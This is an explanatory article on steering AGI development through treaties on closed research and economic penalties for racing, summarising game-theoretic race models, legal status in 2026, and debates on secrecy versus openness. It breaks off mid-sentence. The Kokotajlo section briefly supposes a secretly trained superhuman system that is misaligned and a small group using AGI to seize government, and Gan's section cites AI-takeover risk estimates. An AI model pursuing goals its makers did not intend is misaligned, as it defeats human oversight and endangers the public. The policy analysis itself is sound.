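# Steering AGI development with treaties on closed research and economic penalties for racing

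## What closed AGI research is and how policy could influence it

Closed AGI research is work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a developer hides from outsiders or controls alone. AGI means AI that matches human performance across essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build it. Governments that want to influence how AGI is built and who controls it have two broad options. They can agree on treaties that restrict secret or exclusive projects, or use taxes, liability, sanctions and similar measures to make racing for AGI less profitable.

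Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would substantially exceed humans at all cognitive tasks. A common argument is that AGI would lead fairly directly to ASI, since a system as able as human researchers could work on its own successors.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. It does this through training runs. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and during a training run computers adjust them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data or score well on set tasks. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations if they ran continuously for a hundred days. A law or treaty can use such a total to separate frontier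 work from ordinary computing.

### Four senses of "closed"

People use "closed" for at least four different things, and a rule against one of them may leave the others untouched.

Laboratories can keep their findings unpublished. If a laboratory discovers a cheaper way to train models and tells nobody, outsiders cannot copy or check the method.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a scale of model release from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end are models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models such as Anthropic's Claude 4, which outsiders can query through a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. At the open end, developers also release the training data and code,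 with no restrictions on use. Moving back toward the closed end is difficult. In March 2023, weights that Meta had offered only to approved applicants leaked to the public. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first fought to get the copies taken down. That July, Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for download.

Developers can keep capabilities, or whole projects, secret. A company may not disclose that it has a stronger model than any it sells, or a defence ministry may run a programme that appears in no public budget. A developer can end this kind of secrecy through capability transparency, which means telling outsiders what its systems can do and how it controls them. This does not require releasing the models or methods, which could be dangerous.

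Finally, control can be exclusive, meaning that one company or one state decides what to build, what to use it for and who else may have it. A project with exclusive control can still be open in every other respect. For example, it could publish all its papers while one chief executive makes every decision.

A developer can release a model's weights without being open in other ways. Anyone can run R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the company did not publish the data behind it, and outsiders have no vote on what it trains next. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes a project that has scored large developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of how much they tell the public. In the latest round, which covered 13 companies, DeepSeek scored in the bottom half, as did Alibaba and Meta, the other two best-known publishers of open weights. *The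 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, scored highly without releasing its weights. The two kinds of openness do tend to go together (the top scorer in all three editions so far released its flagship model openly), but one does not guarantee the other. Public disclosure is also becoming rarer, judging by the title of the university's announcement of the results, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

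Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that openness is not a single scale, and that developers should decide separately how much technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, timelines, who sits on the ethics board) to share. She suggested, among other things, publishing the code that defines an AGI's objective and withholding the code that does the optimizing, so that outsiders could check the objective without being able to run the system. She also warned that it is hard to verify how much a company is sharing, which is a problem for any treaty that requires sharing.

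### What a treaty changes and what a penalty changes

Treaties on closed research and economic penalties for racing respond to the same problem. A developer that hurries, or spends less on safety, keeps the benefits of arriving first and leaves much of the added risk to everyone else. Economists call this an externality, a harm that one party's choice imposes on people who had no part in it. The same thing happens in a noisy restaurant, where each table talks a little louder to hear itself and most of the extra noise reaches the other tables. Soon everyone is shouting, although the whole room would prefer quiet. No table can improve its evening by speaking softly on its own, because its guests would stop hearing each other. A situation like this, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, is called an equilibrium.

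A treaty changes what developers may do. Governments might agree to ban training models above a certain number of FLOP, require every large project to admit inspectors, or allow only a joint institution to build AGI. Each government then writes the rule into its own law and enforces it on its own companies. Everyone slows down together, so a developer no longer falls behind by being cautious. But states that stay outside the agreement (holdouts) and members that cheat remain a problem. A treaty therefore needs verification, meaning methods that give each party justified confidence that the others are complying. Verification is hardest for undisclosed projects.

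Economic penalties make racing to AGI less profitable but leave the decision to developers. A tax on computing makes each training run more expensive. Liability makes developers pay for the harm their systems do, and a duty to share the winnings reduces the extra gain from reaching AGI first. States can put similar pressure on each other with sanctions, trade terms and limits on the sale of advanced chips. However, a developer that expects an enormous gain may pay the penalty and carry on. Penalties also don't discourage secrecy unless policymakers design them to. A flat tax on computing, for example, would cost a laboratory that publishes everything as much as one that publishes nothing. Treaties and economic penalties overlap, because treaty members can use sanctions against a state that breaks the treaty.

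### How the question arose

People proposed agreements to restrain AGI research before any system came close to AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) lists several proposals. In 2000, Joy called for researchers to abandon the work. In 2013, Wilson outlined a treaty to keep dangerous projects from moving to countries without rules, and in 2014 Bostrom called for international control, possibly under the United Nations. Other writers proposed worldwide surveillance to find secret projects. Most of this was theory, and nobody had counted how many groups were trying to build AGI or how many of them worked in the open.

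Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, made the first count of AGI projects and found 45. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the count with a wider search and found 72 active projects, as well as many that the first survey had missed. They recorded whether each project published source code and whether it had military links.

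| Projects counted | Total | Code open to all | Code on request | No code found | Known military links | In private corporations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2017, first survey | 45 | 25 | 3 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
| Active in 2017, after the wider search | 70 | 32 | 3 | 35 | 10 | 32 |
| Active in 2020 | 72 | 33 | 5 | 34 | 9 | 39 |

The share of projects with open code fell from 56% to 46% between the two headline surveys, mostly because the search found more projects rather than because the field was closing up. The newly found projects were largely small private companies, which publish less. When the 2017 figures include them, as in the middle row, the share barely changes between 2017 and 2020. The bar for "open" was also low, since a project qualified if it published any code related to its AGI work.

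The military links were mostly grants for basic research. Two projects, Cyc and Soar, had more practical defence applications, but these were tactical. From the public record, Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they added that a serious programme might well be classified. Because the survey used only published information, it could include projects that withhold their code but would miss any project, military or civilian, whose existence was secret. The 2020 search found six projects that had been active but not publicly visible in 2017. Some of them may have been in "stealth mode", working privately before a launch as start-ups often do. Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that about as many active projects were not publicly visible in 2020.

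*Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018), an early paper on an AGI race and a treaty to prevent it, appeared between the two surveys in a journal of the UN's telecommunications agency. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared that states and companies competing to be first would cut corners on safety. They also doubted that the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction (MAD) would keep the peace between states that had AGI. They proposed a "Benevolent AGI Treaty", which every UN member would ratify. A special UN agency would then build the world's first and only AGI with resources from all member countries, much as several countries jointly run the International Space Station. In case the world was not ready to cooperate that closely, they also proposed a watchdog with jurisdiction in every country, which would track state and corporate programmes and could freeze or terminate unlawful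 ones. They thought the watchdog was less likely to come about than the joint project, because they believed it is easier to unite people behind building something than to set up a body that tells everyone else to stop.

This treaty was meant to prevent exclusive control of AGI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted no monopolies and an equal distribution of the benefits, and they described the joint project as a public, open enterprise. Yet they also wanted safeguards against unauthorized copying of the finished AGI, so the model would presumably have stayed closed. Their paper is a sketch, with no treaty text, no definition of the point at which a programme becomes unlawful, and little on why a state that believed itself ahead would sign. Later in 2018, Baum and Yampolskiy both took part in a meeting on AGI and the great powers. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and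 colleagues, reports that the more modest advice there was to begin with concrete issues where less is at stake.

OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites observers who pointed out that the later shift to secrecy coincided with models becoming commercially valuable. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight developers catch up with closed systems within a few months, so withholding weights does not preserve a company's lead for long.

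### The legal position in December 2026

No binding international limit on AGI research exists as of December 2026. The treaty closest in name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026), a European human rights organization, calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, addresses the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it covers almost no AGI research. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and it does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. A company's unreleased model would normally fall outside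 the convention under the research exclusion, and a secret military programme would normally fall outside it on all three grounds.

The convention is also not in force. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, in May 2026. The EU declared that it would implement the convention for private companies through its AI Act. The declaration covers companies that put AI systems on the market, make them available or use them.

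Beyond the convention, there are appeals and voluntary commitments. In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the call in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* and asked for practical solutions. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had by then made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Koh and Walton (2026) were still urging lawyers to start on international regulation in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

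## Why developers race despite a shared danger

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. In July 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

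AI developers who say they want a slower race keep racing, partly because of ordinary commercial pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for extra testing and loses customers to a less careful rival. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. But a catastrophe would be far worse than losing customers, and it would hit the developer that caused it along with everyone else. Two recent models explain why even a danger this large might not make developers slow down.

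### How the catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race between two developers, with the United States and China as the main example. Either could deploy AGI now, at a cost of I. With probability p the AGI is safe and is worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each developer D. The one that deploys first is the leader. The other is the follower, and it gets a share S of AGI's value if all goes well. Their expected payoffs are:

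- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

Both lines include (1 − p)D, the expected loss from a catastrophe, because the follower suffers the catastrophe too. A developer can subtract the second line from the first to see whether leading beats following. The catastrophe term cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)pV − I, so the result does not depend on the size of D.

Suppose the investment I is 1, the chance of safe deployment p is 0.8, the harm from a catastrophe D is 10, and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. The threshold depends on which of three questions the developer, or someone judging on its behalf, is asking. The last column shows the effect of making the catastrophe ten times as bad.

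| Question | V must exceed, if D = 10 | V must exceed, if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better to lead than to follow? | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Does deploying have positive expected value for the leader? | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Does deploying have positive expected value for both developers together? | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Now let AGI be worth 2. The leader expects 1.6 from the AGI, minus 2 for the catastrophe and minus 1 for the investment, for a total of −1.4. A developer with no rival would turn this down. But the follower expects −2, so a developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, and its rival reasons the same way.

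Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe (a larger D) widens the region, because it raises the upper edge and leaves the lower edge unchanged. The third threshold is higher still because a planner acting for both developers counts D twice. Even that threshold is probably too low as a standard for society, since the planner counts only the two developers' losses.

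The same calculation gives a different result for nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero and does not include D. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth more than 3.75 to be the better choice, and that threshold would rise if the war were more destructive. Nuclear deterrence works, when it does, because holding back keeps a state safe, whereas a developer that holds back in Tan's race is still exposed to whatever its rival deploys.

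A developer has even more reason to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. D no longer cancels and now favours deploying, because getting in first seems to reduce the danger. The threshold for deploying falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If the developer puts its rival's probability at 0.7, the threshold falls to zero, and it would deploy an AGI of no commercial value just to keep the rival from deploying one. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, each of whom has justified building frontier AI partly on the grounds that others would do it less well. Rival developers can each believe that their own AGI would be safer, although at most one of them can be right.

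Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not by itself stop the race. Such an accident might convince everyone that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the choice between leading and following. The accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

### Whether the rival would really go ahead

All of this depends on Tan's developer assuming that if it waits, its rival will deploy at once with the same 20% chance of catastrophe. Under that assumption, waiting does not lower the risk.

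That is a strong assumption, and it fits poorly with another part of the same model, in which p rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. On Tan's formula, getting from 0.8 to 0.9 takes about 43% more research time. If a developer holds back and its rival takes that extra time before deploying, the follower's expected loss is 1 rather than 2. Leading then beats following only if AGI is worth more than 2.5, or more than 13.75 if D is 100. So the size of the catastrophe cancels out exactly only if the rival will deploy the same unsafe system whatever anyone else does.

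*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models a race in which both sides might hold back. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less into reducing risk. One will get AGI first and receive A, and the other will receive a smaller payoff, B. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c that they would otherwise avoid.

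If a country accelerates while its rival holds to the baseline, it improves its chance of being first, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). It also incurs the shared loss c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. If c is larger, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the country would accelerate if c were 1 but not if c were 3.

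If a country's rival is already accelerating, the country faces the cost c whatever it does, so it ignores c and accelerates too. This is Tan's cancellation in different notation. Tan and the RAND team agree on how to respond to a rival that is racing, but disagree about whether a developer has to treat its rival as racing.

Tan's own numbers show how much turns on this. Take the case where AGI is worth 2, and add the possibility that neither developer deploys, which leaves both at zero. If both rush, give each an even chance of getting there first. One developer's payoffs are then:

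| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −2 |
| Developer deploys | −1.4 | −1.7 |

Each developer does better by matching its rival, waiting if the rival waits and deploying if the rival deploys. Both outcomes are stable, and both developers prefer the one where nobody deploys. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each chase a rabbit if they suspect the others of leaving. Tan's "suicide region" becomes a stag hunt everywhere between 1.25 and 3.75 once mutual waiting is an option.

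Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same view in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they call the race for superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would be decisive in war and states put survival first, then racing is extremely dangerous. In a model where stopping removes any further danger, Fudenberg and Koh also find that high risk turns the problem into one of coordination.

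*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer's rival has paused, building alone leads to either winning or doom. When doom is as bad as winning is good, building stops being worthwhile at a 50% chance of doom. The threshold falls to 10% when doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% when it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a paused rival cannot win. One commenter objected that leaders may see winning as more than a modest benefit. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, and would need a much higher chance of doom before pausing.

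Tan replies that the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues describes the moment before a race begins, when each side can still choose whether to cooperate. Tan's model describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate. That fits a developer that expects its rival to deploy next week. It is less convincing for a race that lasts years, in which developers make many decisions and can see a good deal of what the others are doing. Tan also concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. But in a stag hunt, the two sides can cooperate without a change in payoffs. Each needs good evidence that the other is really waiting, which is hard to get.

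Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the two countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI progress along the way. In this version, restraint can last even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works as long as steady development yields more than a permanent race. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish acceleration. It also can't deter acceleration that goes unnoticed, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

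Some of the RAND model's simplifications favour cooperation. It assumes that both countries have the same information and agree on the size of the danger, c. If one of them privately thinks c is small, it will accelerate, and the other should expect it to. The model also treats one country accelerating as just as dangerous as both doing so. It shows that restraint can be stable, but not whether two suspicious governments would ever reach it. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium in the stag hunt, and the world is starting from that equilibrium.

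### How much speed the race adds

Neither of these models includes calendar time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how many months a race cuts from the development of very advanced AI and how much danger it adds.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up each month and makes later models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that arrive earlier have better odds.

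Waiting lowers the risk here. In the main scenario, each additional month of safety research removes about 8% of future danger, though a slower lab also spends longer with dangerous models in use. Gan finds that if safety knowledge did not accumulate, neither the racing labs nor an industry acting together would have any reason to slow down.

A lab will keep slowing down until it would lose as much as it gains from one more month of delay. Gan writes this condition as V = Nr + k(N − 1)w. Here V is the value of a month's delay, meaning how much less dangerous a lab's project is if it arrives a month later, whereas Tan used V for the value of AGI. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much value a payoff loses for each month it is delayed), k measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

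Suppose a common rule makes every lab delay by a month. The danger falls by the full V. Each lab is paid a month later, which costs it r, but its odds of winning stay the same because no lab gains on another. The delay is worth it whenever V is greater than r.

Now suppose one lab delays alone. It runs only one of the N projects, so the total danger falls by V/N. The other labs also benefit, but the lab gives that no weight. It still loses r, and it also loses ground to N − 1 rivals who want the same prize. Adding up its losses and multiplying through by N gives the formula.

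Gan's main scenario has three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55% of the time. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger by at least 0.25%. For a racing lab, the month is worthwhile only if it cuts the danger by at least 8.3%, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting and 0.5 points from ignoring the benefit to the other labs, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

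| Scenario, with 75% risk at full speed | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, not estimates of what will happen. Gan took them from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from August 2026, and describes the result as an illustrative scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing on capability research, and chose the value of k to match. The contest's large role therefore follows to a considerable degree from these assumptions. The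 exercise does establish that if labs are racing this hard, and if a month of delay is worth 8.3%, then impatience and disregard for others are not enough to explain the racing.

Even with a research share of only 0.06%, the takeoff still finishes after 69 months because computing power in the model doubles every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold by the end. Keeping a common rule in place for nearly six years while the temptation to break it grew at that rate would be a remarkable political achievement. The more modest rule in the last row, with at most a year's delay, still lowers the risk from 75% to 47%.

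Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, which a group of forecasters gave as the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Racing labs still require a reduction in risk about seven times as large as the common rule requires before they accept another month of delay.

Making the prize independent of speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the main scenario, where full-speed risk is 75%, and 69% in the milder one, where it is 25%. These shares depend on whether one first removes the contest for the prize or the labs' disregard for harm to others. The two pressures multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the harm it does to others responds more strongly to any reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the main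 scenario and 44% in the milder one. So if the danger is moderate, the prize may not be the main problem.

Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, the model can no longer reproduce its own starting point. Labs would spend more than half of their computing on capability research even if speed won them nothing, because the danger would be too small to justify waiting. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%. These figures are not directly comparable because the surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, but the 75% scenario is still a poor guide for a reader who agrees with the typical researcher.

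### The number of competitors

More competition makes the race more dangerous in both of the models that address this. In Gan's main scenario, two labs devote 11% of their computing to capability research and face a 53% risk, while three labs devote 50% and face a 75% risk. Four or five labs devote all the computing not reserved for safety to capability research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% risk. Each new lab is another rival that could win the race, and it also shrinks the part of the total danger that any one lab controls. These figures assume that adding a lab does not in itself add danger. If it does, a lab may respond to newcomers by slowing down, but the overall risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, with up to five labs.

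Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry with a fixed pool of resources, in which each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This is the same trap Tan describes, but in this model it arises only when there are enough firms.

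The critical number also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, more resources can improve safety, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI has reason to spend some of them on making it safe. A limit on computing power might then do harm. The three economists see a case for policies that reduce the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Such policies would leave fewer people in control of the technology, and treaties on closed research are supposed to help prevent control by one company or state.

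### What one careful lab can achieve

Gan finds that one lab leading by example reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. When one of the three labs is held to the common rule's very low research share, the other two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. With a milder cut to 10%, a single lab achieves 30% of the reduction from a rule holding everyone to 10%.

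Most of that improvement comes from one of the three dangerous projects nearly stopping. This alone would have cut the risk to about 61%, even if the two rivals had carried on as before. The rivals slowed in response to its example, but that accounts for only the remaining four percentage points.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, this is possible but not guaranteed. Rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with what each lab would have without it, and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between the two. Nobody has measured which side the real industry is on, so there is little evidence for or against the claim that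 one lab's restraint would lead others to slow down.

Better safety work can also encourage labs to go faster, which offsets some of its benefit. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan approximates the best such an agreement could do by raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing. The risk falls to 54%, but because the work is safer, the labs feel able to go faster and put all their remaining computing into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

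This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may call for industry-wide rules even if it has no public spirit, because a rule that binds its rivals relieves it of the pressure to cut corners. In these models, no single employer could provide the help in pacing frontier AI development that the employees asked for.

### What a policy has to change

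A government that wants less racing can shrink the prize for arriving first, raise the cost of speed to each lab, or bind everyone to the same limit. Gan's main scenario shows roughly how much each would reduce the risk. If arriving early counted for half as much in the contest, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. It would fall to 33% if each lab bore all the danger created by its own research but still competed for the prize, and to 6% if all labs were bound to the same limit.

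Tan's model allows for both prize-sharing and liability, because a larger S reduces the loss from following and a penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. A common rule has the largest effect with these numbers, but it does not change the prize. A lab that secretly broke the rule would gain a head start over rivals that complied.

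## Whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous

Secrecy lets a lab break a shared rule unnoticed, which is one reason to want less of it. Some researchers argue that openness would slow a race even without a rule. Others think it would make the race worse, though the two groups often have different kinds of openness in mind.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is itself likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. A policy that slowed the race might therefore also reduce secrecy.

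### If every lab published every finding

In one version of Gan's model, the three racing labs publish their capability findings immediately, so they all work from one shared frontier and finish the takeoff period together. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source, and proves that the labs would slow to the pace of a common rule even if nobody imposed one.

Part of the reason is that no lab can get ahead, so each wins the prize one time in three however much research it does. Sharing also removes the hazard externality. One lab's extra research still adds a third of the danger that the whole industry would add by speeding up, but it now moves the common frontier only a third as far, so the lab gets only a third of the earlier arrival. The lab therefore faces the same trade-off as the whole industry and stops speeding up at the same point, where the benefit of a month's delay equals the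 loss from discounting (V = r).

In the main scenario, full publication lowers the labs' average research share to the common rule's 0.06%. This fixes only the average, so one lab could do nearly all the research while the others did almost none.

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. First, labs publish late, and a lab keeps its head start until it publishes. At Gan's value for k, a three-month delay would multiply the lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25, and a six-month delay by about 1.6. Second, labs keep some research to themselves, which gives them a private reason to hurry again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which are not part of the model. The result also provides no way to make labs comply, and a lab would be most tempted to withhold its most valuable discovery.

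In the model, every lab also has the same computing power and sets aside the same fixed share for safety research, so no lab can pull ahead once findings are shared. Real labs could still buy more chips or skimp on safety, and much of the case against openness depends on that possibility.

### Too few people checking

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy because it leaves too few people to check whether a system is safe. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that the public typically learns of a frontier capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects a company with AGI to stay quiet for longer while it uses the system to automate its own research and build stronger systems, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and being shut down. He thinks they would probably tell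 the White House, because a president who shares the secret is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor than to close the project.

If AGI were developed in secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely end up believing that a superhuman system was safe when it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. If the system was safe, the same small group would hold unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government.

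Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity. He believed that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection was for responsible people to reach AGI first. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can in any case, and he expects even responsible people to be tempted to abuse that much power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out whatever American companies try to hide. As a precedent, he cites the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

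Kokotajlo still opposes releasing the weights, because terrorists could use them. He wants capability transparency. Once its systems exceed certain test scores, a company would publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticize it without getting approval first. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

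Gan's claim that rivals have no speed in reserve is the weakest part of his argument. In his main scenario, racing labs still use 45% of their computing to serve customers, and a frightening announcement might persuade them to move some of it into research. His claim that secrets leak to rivals anyway rests mainly on one historical case. If it is right, though, secrecy is not worthwhile, because rivals learn enough to react while people who might have caught a mistake remain uninformed. The argument about oversight holds even if rivals do speed up somewhat, provided that outside reviewers catch enough errors to make up for it.

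Ben Goertzel, one of the people behind the open-source AGI project OpenCog, wanted far more openness than this. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), he defended developing AGI in public, including its code. He accepted that any particular finished AGI might be safer with a well-chosen group than with everyone, but he thought this overlooked how the way people develop an AGI affects what they end up with. He expected a large and varied community to notice risks that a company with something to sell would overlook. If a small, careful group could do better, it could copy the public code and build its own version. He conceded that openness makes malicious people more likely to get hold of an AGI, but he thought closed development makes an AGI more likely to go wrong in the hands of people with narrow commercial or military aims.

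Goertzel thought the case for secrecy depended on how AGI turns out to work. If it depends on one fairly simple trick, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, assuming that its owners are trustworthy. If it takes years of work on many different components, outsiders have more to contribute, and departing employees will leak the design anyway. His model was Linux, the operating system that volunteers and companies develop together. But a volunteer can modify Linux on an ordinary computer, whereas retraining a frontier model takes vast computing power, so public code alone would not let a community develop one in the same way. He offered no evidence that open projects produce safer systems, and said he had no knockout argument.

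### When knowledge makes teams less careful

Kokotajlo's old worry that news of a rival's progress makes developers reckless has a formal version. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

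Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 1, a team finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public, e is 0.5, and the strongest team is 0.1 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, the runner-up must go just below 0.1 to win, which would give it a slightly less than 10% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, to the runner-up, so it has no reason to cut its safety level that far. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would try to overtake it. The leader therefore settles at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two teams that know they are evenly matched take almost no precautions.

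If each team knows only its own capability, the strong ones can afford to be careful and the weak ones gamble. But a weak team wins only when all its rivals are weak too, so its gamble often does no harm. If teams know nothing, not even their own strength, they all choose the same safety level. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

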